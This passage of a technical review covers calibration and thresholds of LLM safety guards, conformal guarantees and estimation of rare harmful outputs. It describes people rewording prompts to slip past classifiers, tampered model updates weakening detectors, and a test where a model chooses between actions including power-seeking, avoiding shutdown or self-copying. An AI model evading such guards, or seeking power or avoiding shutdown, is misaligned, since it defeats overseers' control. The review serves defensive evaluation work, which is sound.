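Temperature scaling was safer but helped little when the temperature was fitted on labels from another source. On one collection of prompts, such a temperature lowered the average ECE of three versions of the guard model Llama Guard from 25.3% to 24.1%. A temperature fitted on 100 labelled prompts from the same source as the collection lowered it to 18.7%.

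Newer guards still make errors with high confidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often guards were wrong with more than 90% confidence and proposed LLaDA-Guard, which makes fewer such errors. LLaDA-Guard uses a masked-diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. It hides some of the words and measures how well the model restores them when the text is labeled safe and when it is labeled unsafe. The difference between the two log-likelihoods serves as the log-odds of harm.

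Across seven collections, LLaDA-Guard had the lowest ECE of 13 guards (8.8%) and the lowest log loss (0.33). Qwen3Guard, which ranked texts best, had an ECE of 13.8% and a substantially higher rate of confident errors. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard had almost the same ECE (12.7% and 12.6%) but very different log losses (1.69 and 0.50). Stating 50% for every text would have given a log loss of 0.69, so Llama Guard 4 must have given some wrong answers with near certainty, which its ECE alone would not show.

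LLaDA-Guard calculates its probabilities as if half of all texts were harmful, so they need the base-rate correction before use on real traffic. Lek and colleagues also tested a version of the same network that outputs the verdict directly, but they compared only its ranking and F1, not its calibration. LLaDA-Guard's better calibration may therefore come partly from the underlying network.

### The risk that an unfinished answer turns harmful

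A guard that reads an answer while the model is still writing it cannot know how the answer will end, since the same opening can lead to a refusal or to harmful instructions. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) define the risk as the probability that the finished answer will be unsafe. They estimate it by having the model complete each opening 16 times and a classifier judge each completion. If 4 of the 16 are judged unsafe, the training target is 25%. They train ProbGuard with log loss to predict these targets from the probabilities that the model gave to possible tokens in the opening.

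After ten tokens, ProbGuard's ECE averaged 0.037 over nine combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.131 for the best of 13 other methods. It had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations and the lowest ECE in eight. The comparison favours ProbGuard, because most of the other methods were built to recognise harm in a text, not to predict how it will end, and because the test prompts came from the same three datasets as the training prompts.

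Each target is based on only 16 completions, which makes it too noisy to check risks near zero. Training can average out this noise over many similar openings, but it would not remove errors by the judge, which flagged 5.8% of safe answers in one dataset. On the same dataset, Huang and colleagues found that the 16-completion targets typically differed by 0.07 from targets based on 128 completions. That difference alone would add about 0.005 to a Brier score, about a third of ProbGuard's score of 0.014 on that dataset.

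In a test on disguised requests from two other collections, ProbGuard stopped nearly all harmful answers after ten tokens. The share that got through fell from 54% to 0.8% on one collection and from 38% to 0.7% on the other. The test included no harmless requests, so it does not show how many ordinary answers the same threshold would interrupt.

### Why rare misses vanish from the average

ECE pools harmful and harmless cases, and the harmful ones can have little effect on it, as a short argument based on a proposition in *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) shows. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of harm in case i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the case is harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the guard confidently misses m harmful cases in a set of N cases.

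1. In each bin, the number of cases times the gap between average probability and observed frequency equals |Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)|. ECE is the sum of these amounts over all bins, divided by N.
2. A single case changes its bin's sum by at most 1, because pᵢ and yᵢ both lie between 0 and 1. A bin with mₖ misses therefore has an amount at most mₖ larger than it would have without them.
3. Adding up the bins, the misses contribute at most m/N to ECE.

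If 1,000 of a million messages are harmful and the guard gives all of them a zero probability of harm, they add at most 0.001 to its expected calibration error (ECE). Biswas tested a detector on 838 cases, 60 of them harmful, and measured an error of 0.06 across all cases but 0.91 on the harmful cases alone.

However, the error on harmful messages alone is not a pure measure of calibration. If 0.1% of messages are harmful, a guard that gives every message a 0.1% probability of harm is perfectly calibrated, but its error on harmful messages is 0.999. Even with both the calibration error and the error on harmful messages, an operator can't work out how much harm a guard stops without knowing the share of harmful messages it catches at a stated false-positive rate.

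### Thresholds set on tidy prompts

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a detector's false-positive rate carries over to real users' prompts. It covered four detectors that read a language model's internal signals and one that measures how unusual the wording is, each on four models. For each combination of detector and model, the threshold was the 95th percentile of scores on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, so about 5% of similar prompts should be flagged. The table shows the share flagged among 500 harmless prompts that real users had sent to a public chatbot.

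| Detector | Target | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 5% | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 5% | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 5% | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 5% | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Unusual wording | 5% | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 pairs exceeded the target. With only 200 prompts for setting the threshold, chance could explain false-alarm rates up to about 9%, but most of the rates were higher. For MTK, a threshold set on equally few real prompts gave fewer false alarms than the Dolly threshold, so the main cause is that real users' prompts got higher scores than curated ones, not the small sample.

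Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the false-positive rate back to roughly 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer harmful prompts. The linear probe's average catch rate on Llama-2 fell from 95% to 71%, and GradSafe's on Mistral fell from 75% to 35%. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 42% of harmful prompts on average, even though their average AUROC reached 0.96.

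A detector can rank harmful prompts above most harmless ones and still catch few of them. If every harmful prompt of some kind scores at the 94th percentile of harmless prompts, the AUROC for that kind is 0.94, but a threshold at the 95th percentile misses them all. Something close to this happened with MTK on one kind of harmful prompt on Llama-2. Its AUROC was 0.94, but it caught only 11% of those prompts at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and caught all of them at 7.6%.

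Tehabsim and colleagues could sometimes repair such a gap by adding prompts similar to the missed ones to the examples that MTK compares new prompts with. On Llama-3, this raised the catch rate for the missed kind from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven kinds fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered both the catch rate for the missed kind and the average for the others.

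Other detectors have shown larger failures. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset flagged all 120 harmless conversations from another source, while a threshold set on a different dataset flagged none. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), thresholds carried over from other data blocked most harmless requests that shared topics with harmful ones, although one standard test had shown few false alarms.

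A threshold can also become outdated even if the traffic stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested detectors that read a model's internal signals, keeping their thresholds fixed after the model was updated. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1%, while AUROC changed by at most 0.006 in the main tests.

### A guarantee with a condition

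Conformal prediction turns any score into a decision rule with a guaranteed success rate. It usually outputs a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability γ, such as 90%. It doesn't need calibrated probabilities or assumptions about the shape of the data, but it does require the cases used for fitting and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning their joint probability is the same in any order. Independent draws from one population meet this condition.

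*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applies the idea to conversations in which a user gradually leads a model towards a harmful answer. Its rule ends a conversation when an alarm score reaches a threshold. The guarantee rests on a simple argument about ranks.

1. Take n past harmful conversations. For each, record the highest alarm score it had reached by its first harmful answer, before the user saw that answer. Any threshold up to that number would have stopped the conversation in time.
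2. Sort these numbers from high to low and put the threshold at the k-th, where k is (n + 1)γ rounded up.
3. If a new harmful conversation is exchangeable with the old ones, its number is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. It therefore reaches the threshold with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least γ.

With 60 past conversations and γ = 90%, k is 55 and the probability is 55/61, or 90.2%. A guarantee of 99.9% needs at least 999 past conversations. With fewer, k is larger than the number of past conversations, and the only rule that meets the guarantee is to end every conversation immediately.

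The guarantee holds on average across harmful conversations, so the rule may miss one kind of harm much more often than another. The guarantee also places no limit on false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues allowed 5% of harmless conversations to end early, between 3% and 47% of the harmful ones still produced a harmful answer, depending on the dataset.

Tests on 78 combinations of dataset, setting and classifier showed no statistically significant violation of the guarantee. A further test deliberately broke the exchangeability condition by fitting the threshold on 10 of the 13 kinds of harmful conversation and applying it to the other three. The success rate still met the target in most cases, but not all. This is encouraging, but the test used only one dataset, and the same language model had produced all 13 kinds. A new kind poses no problem if it triggers the alarm as strongly as the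 old ones, but the theory doesn't ensure that it will.

Larger shifts can make the stated success rate unreliable. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) applied conformal prediction with a 90% target to tasks with data from before and during the Covid-19 pandemic. On data similar to the fitting data, the prediction sets contained the right answer 84% to 99.9% of the time. On later data, the rate ranged from 12% to 100%. Standard tests for distribution shift flagged every task, including those where the guarantee still held, so they could not identify the failures.

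### When people adapt to the classifier

People who want a harmful answer can reword a request until the classifier lets it through, which shifts the inputs towards those the classifier gets wrong. The miss rate on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how often someone who keeps trying will succeed. If a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and 100 different attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. Others can then copy the successful request.

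Such a shift is hard to see in an operator's statistics. If a guard screens a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, and flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest, it raises 10,890 alerts and lets 100 harmful messages through. If people then reword all 1,000 harmful messages so that the guard passes them, the harmful share of passed messages rises tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, but alerts fall by only 8%, which could look like an improvement. The false-positive rate stays the same, and the additional misses add at most 0.0009 to ECE. Someone who reads 1,000 of the passed messages at random has a 36% chance of finding nothing harmful.

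Conformal prediction offers protection here only if the fitting data come from people already adapting to the guard. Zhang and colleagues point out that people may change tactics within a conversation without violating exchangeability, as long as each conversation comes from someone drawn at random from the same population. But a person who has learned the threshold from earlier refusals no longer belongs to the population that produced the fitting data.

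Online methods don't assume a fixed population. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts its threshold after each case, according to whether the prediction set contained the right label. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) compared it with a method that needs much less feedback, on prompts rewritten to evade a safeguard. The rewriting cut the underlying classifier's accuracy from 79% to 59%. The new method's prediction sets still contained the right label at least as often as its theoretical guarantee required, but they had to include more labels, which makes them less useful for deciding what to block. Adaptive conformal inference achieved similar coverage with somewhat smaller sets, but it needs the true label after every prediction, and usually nobody labels the harmful messages that a classifier lets through.

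Resetting the threshold on recent traffic needs no new labels, but harmful prompts can contaminate the sample. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* tested this with 1,000 reference prompts and a false-positive target of 1%. When the highest-scoring harmful prompts made up 1% of the sample, they filled the top percentile, the threshold rose to their level, and the detectors caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

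Checking the model's answers as well as the requests gives some protection, because users have less control over how the answers look. The guards that Liu and colleagues tested had an average ECE of 51% on disguised requests and 20% on the answers to them. Operators can also regularly test the guard on a private set of labelled harmful prompts. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, such a set revealed every case in which a tampered model update had weakened a detector without setting off checks on its AUROC and estimated error rates. Operators have to update the set as people find new approaches, because the old prompts don't test whether the guard catches them.

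## Estimating how often a language model does something rare

A test set of harmful prompts can miss a rare failure because developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send it billions. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so a model can refuse the same request hundreds of times and then comply. If a failure never appears in testing, developers have no positive cases on which to fit a recalibration map and have to extrapolate from what they can measure.

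### How risk grows with the number of queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. If 3 of 1,000 sampled answers contain dangerous instructions, the elicitation probability is about 0.3%. They forecast three measures of risk for n deployment queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ.

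- **Worst-query risk**: the largest of the pᵢ.
- **Behaviour frequency**: the share of queries whose pᵢ exceeds a threshold such as 50%, so that they produce the behaviour routinely.
- **Aggregate risk**: 1 − Πᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour when each query gets one answer.

Aggregate risk can be high even if each query has an elicitation probability of only one in a million.

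| Queries | Expected harmful answers | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

Finding no harmful answers in a test of 1,000 queries provides little reassurance here. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with an average probability of 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful answers in a million queries.

If the queries are independent draws from one population, the expected aggregate risk depends only on their average elicitation probability. The table would therefore be the same if 1 query in 10,000 had a probability of 1% and all the others had zero. But a developer who measured the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 such queries would have only a 9.5% chance of including even one risky query. A forecast has to allow for queries riskier than any in the test set.

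Even when failures are common, sampling only a few answers per prompt can miss many of the prompts that cause them. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sampled answers from Qwen 2.5 7B to 5,694 prompts. With five answers per prompt, 7.50% of answers were unsafe and 771 prompts had at least one unsafe answer. With 150 answers per prompt, the unsafe share was 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer roughly doubled to 1,554. Some of the additional failures are probably judging errors, since the automated judge agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of answers.

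### Extrapolating from the ten highest probabilities

Like the researchers who study heavy rain, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory to extend a tail beyond the data.

1. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. They take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries with a higher score) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
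3. They extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

The line is straight if the highest scores behave like the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of the few limiting shapes that the theory allows. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries all have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% all have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third at each tenfold step, so the forecast minimum is 10^−2.67 (0.2%) for the riskiest 0.01% and 10^−1.78 (1.7%) for the riskiest 0.001%.

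Extending the line magnifies small errors in the test set. If the starting value for the riskiest 0.1% of queries were 10^−4.5 instead, about a third as high, the last forecast would be 0.3%, about a sixth as high. In a test set of 1,000 queries, a single query determines that starting value.

For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with results on 10,000 to 90,000 others, or up to 500,000 resampled ones for aggregate risk. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it. This measure misses every other way of giving the same information. The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

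| Forecast | Extreme-value fit | Normal distribution fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50. The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the 1.7 figure covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least about 2,500 on average. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries lowered the average error from 2.0 to 1.3. The extreme-value fit underestimated the worst query's risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal distribution, so its errors were more often on the cautious side.

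Forecasts were much closer when the probabilities were larger. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and counted any that contained the key word. The average error for the worst query was 0.17, a factor of 1.5, while using the highest probability in the test set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47. The forecasts were closer partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, so if the worst query has a probability of 30%, a forecast can be at most about three times too high.

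In a third test, the model chose between two actions, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The queries differed in their instructions about the assistant's role. The forecast error for the worst instructions averaged 0.06, but it was 0.19 on the questions where a developer would need a forecast, which are those where no instructions in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than not.

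All these forecasts cover at most three orders of magnitude, because the researchers needed to measure the outcome to check the forecasts. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would cover six.

### Importance sampling and recombined activations

One can also estimate the probability of a precisely defined output directly, without extrapolating from many queries. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies models that always output their highest-scoring token. Only the input is random, such as a string of random Spanish words, and the task is to estimate how often the model outputs a particular token.

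Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution Q that makes the event more common, then corrects for having done so. If P is the original distribution,

P(event) = average over Q of [P(x) / Q(x)] · 1{event happens on x}.

Suppose one input in a million triggers the event, and the researcher samples from a distribution Q that makes every such input 100,000 times as likely. About 100 of 1,000 inputs drawn from Q will trigger it. Each hit gets a weight of 1/100,000, so the estimated rate is 100 × 1/100,000 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million inputs to produce as many hits. The weights have the same form as those used to correct for covariate shift, but here they are known exactly because the researcher chooses Q.

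Wu and Hilton built Q in two ways. One raises the probability of each token at each position according to how much it would help the target token. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can use combinations of tokens. Both must find inputs that trigger the event, or their estimate is zero. In an extreme example, a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. We can estimate the probability of a given hash by treating the output as random, even though nobody can find an input that produces it.

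Activation extrapolation avoids this search by using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Its main version records the final activations for many ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines the parts from different inputs. Suppose the event happens exactly when both parts have unusual values, and each part has one once in 10,000 inputs. If the parts are independent, the event has a probability of 10⁻⁸. A sample of 65,536 inputs will almost certainly not contain the event, but it will contain six or seven unusual values of each part. Recombining them gives 4.3 billion pairs, of which about 43 have two unusual values, matching the event's true probability. The estimate is wrong if the unusual values tend to occur together or never occur together, which is possible because uncorrelated parts aren't necessarily independent.

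Wu and Hilton tested these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to find tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, then allowed each method about 65,536 inputs. The table shows the typical factor by which each method's estimates were off, calculated from its average squared error in the logarithm of the probability.

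| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal distribution fitted to score gaps | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

These figures overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which nobody would know in a real application. The adjustment also replaced estimates of zero with positive numbers.

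### Reaching a rare event in stages

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates the same probabilities by multilevel splitting, which breaks a very rare event into a series of fairly common ones.

1. Record 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs, and score each by how close the target token comes to being the model's output.
2. Set a threshold that about 40% of them reach. Discard the rest and replace them with copies of the survivors.
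3. Move each copy in 900 small random steps. Reject any step that falls below the threshold, and favour activations that are plausible under a distribution fitted to ordinary ones.
4. Repeat with higher thresholds until the target token wins, then multiply the surviving shares.

Roughly 23 rounds can reach an event with a probability of one in a billion, since 0.4²³ is about 10⁻⁹. The fraction that survives each round is easy to estimate because it is about 800 of the 2,000 activations.

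The result depends on the distribution fitted in step 3. For random hexadecimal strings, Parulekar and Liu tried several distributions on 12 target tokens. With a normal distribution, 92% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low, compared with 8% for the heavier-tailed distribution in their main tests. The procedure can also reach activations that no actual text would produce.

### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

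Squared error is a poor way to compare such estimates. If the true probability is 1 in a billion, an estimate of 1 in a million is 1,000 times too high, but its squared error is about 10⁻¹². An estimate of 1.1 in 100,000 for a true probability of 1 in 100,000 has about the same squared error, although it is only 10% too high. A method that always answers zero would have a squared error of at most 10⁻¹⁰ on any of these tokens.

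Parulekar and Liu use a family of scores that includes squared error as a special case. For a true probability p and an estimate q,

loss = ∫ₚ^q (t − p) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates, and the small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. Dividing the loss by p^(2−α) makes the penalty for a tenfold error about the same at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹. Ignoring ε, a tenfold error has these penalties.

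| α | Corresponding score | Ten times too high | Ten times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Half the squared error | 40.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 | Log loss, approximately | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | – | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito loss | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 3 | – | 0.4 | 40.5 |

Log loss is very sensitive to near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong, and it penalises overestimates of a tiny probability more than underestimates. Without the division by p^(2−α), a tenfold error at 10⁻⁹ would also count only one ten-thousandth as much under log loss as the same error at 10⁻⁵.

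Parulekar and Liu point out that the division gives nobody a reason to misstate a probability they know. But α does affect the best estimate for someone who is unsure. If 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ seem equally likely, the estimate with the lowest expected loss is 10⁻⁷ at α = 1.5, 5 × 10⁻⁶ at α = 2, and almost 10⁻⁵ at α = 3. For an audit of catastrophic risks they suggest an α between 3 and 6, which in effect makes the best estimate close to the highest plausible value.

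Changing α reversed the ranking of the two best methods. The table shows average losses without any adjustment to known true probabilities.

| α | Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 |
| 1.5 | Recombined activations | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| 1.5 | Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| 2 | Splitting | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
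| 2 | Recombined activations | 7.9 | 2,020 | 857 |
| 2 | Importance sampling, random walk | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

Recombination tends to overestimate, which is penalized only lightly at α = 2. Splitting is more accurate on average, but a few of its estimates are far too low, and these account for most of its average penalty at α = 2. Importance sampling often returned zero. It had beaten recombination in the earlier comparison, so that ranking probably depended on the adjustment, although Parulekar and Liu also fixed a programming error that had put recombination at a disadvantage.

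In repeated runs on selected tokens, the standard deviation of splitting's errors ranged from 0.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 5) to 3.1 (a factor of more than 1,000), depending on the model and the kind of input. For recombination, it ranged from 0.6 to 1.8 orders of magnitude. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long as recombination.

The true probabilities are themselves uncertain. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ happens about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured frequency has a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the tokens with the fewest occurrences, splitting no longer consistently beat recombination at α = 1.5.

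### Rare answers to a single prompt

Chatbots give long answers, which vary because of random sampling as well as differences between queries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate a single query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model answers it harmfully. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations to weaken its refusals. They sample answers from this version and have another model judge which are harmful. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

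If the two versions of the model differ too much, a few answers get very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the versions, or switch to the original model after the opening tokens. On 313 harmful requests and five open models, their estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally matched those from 10,000 samples of the original model.

The comparison left out requests for which none of the 10,000 answers was harmful, so it cannot show whether estimates far below 1 in 10,000 are right. Errors by the judge also matter more as the event gets rarer. The judge flagged at least one of Llama-3.1-8B's 10,000 answers as harmful for 74% of requests, compared with 1.6% when the model gave only its most likely answer. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe answers would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were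 safe. The actual false-alarm rate was probably lower, since the judge flagged at least one of Olmo-3-7B's answers for only 18% of requests.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) bias the distribution of texts without using an unsafe version of the model. They multiply the probability of each text by e^(−λφ), where φ is a measured property of the text and λ sets the strength and direction of the bias. With λ = −1, if one text scores ten points higher than another, its probability relative to the other increases by a factor of about 22,000. To sample from the biased distribution, they repeatedly cut a text at some point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the result by a rule that makes the long-run frequency of each text match that distribution. They then combine samples from several values of λ and remove the bias.

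Dorman and colleagues tested the method on an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, mainly using one opening line about a rhinoceros. They measured the text's reading difficulty and its log-probability. For the same number of generated tokens, the method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could, with much narrower confidence intervals in the tails. The true tail probabilities are unknown, and doubling the length of the runs changed some tail estimates by nearly their full size, so they conclude only that the estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

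The method also needs a property that varies smoothly, as reading difficulty does. If a judge labels nearly every answer "safe", the procedure has no direction in which to move.

### When deployment queries differ from test queries

Every estimate so far applies to a particular prompt or distribution of inputs. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and say they did not study shifts between them. They suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small trial release, but concede that people may adapt their queries to the model or use it in new settings. Parulekar and Liu give distribution shift as a reason to estimate rare events, but their experiments do not cover it. Dorman and colleagues leave the variety of users' prompts to future work.

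A small change in the mix of queries can invalidate a forecast. Suppose the test queries have an average elicitation probability of 1 in a million, but 1% of deployment queries are of another kind, with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The overall average is then 11 times as high, and the aggregate risk over 100,000 queries rises from 9.5% to 67%.

In the closest thing to a test of this, Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways. The rewrites were ordinary paraphrases, not attempts to get past safeguards. The table shows estimated elicitation probabilities for two requests picked at random.

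| Request | Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning someone over their gender | Phi-4 | 5 in a trillion | 0.15% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 in 10 million | 0.14% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| Spreading xenophobia | Phi-4 | 9.3 in 10 million | 19% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 in 10 million | 28% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2 in 10,000 | 45% |

Choosing the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect somewhat, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewrites produced harmful answers sooner. An accurate estimate for one wording can be almost irrelevant to another. For example, if one user in 25 chose the riskiest wording of the xenophobia request, Phi-4's average probability of a harmful answer would be at least 0.76%, about 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording.

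Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst query in a held-out set, and the forecasts were close. But they made the two sets by splitting the 7,725 rewrites at random, so paraphrases of the same request appeared in both. The result supports forecasts for more queries of the same kind, as in the study by Jones and colleagues, but not for queries from a different population.

Wu and Hilton propose testing on a distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input that might occur in deployment. In principle, this guarantees a limit on the event's probability in deployment. If no input is more than C times as likely in deployment as in the test distribution, the event is at most C times as likely too. For example, if the event's estimated probability in the test distribution is 10⁻⁹ and C is 1,000, its probability in deployment is at most one in a million.

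But for text, C can be enormous. A test distribution that draws 30 tokens from 1,000 equally likely ones gives any particular prompt a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰. If someone finds one prompt that triggers the behavior and sends it every time, C is 10⁹⁰ and the guarantee is useless. Refitting the forecast on recent queries during deployment, as Jones and colleagues suggest, would help with gradual changes in usage, but it cannot account for a prompt that nobody has sent yet.
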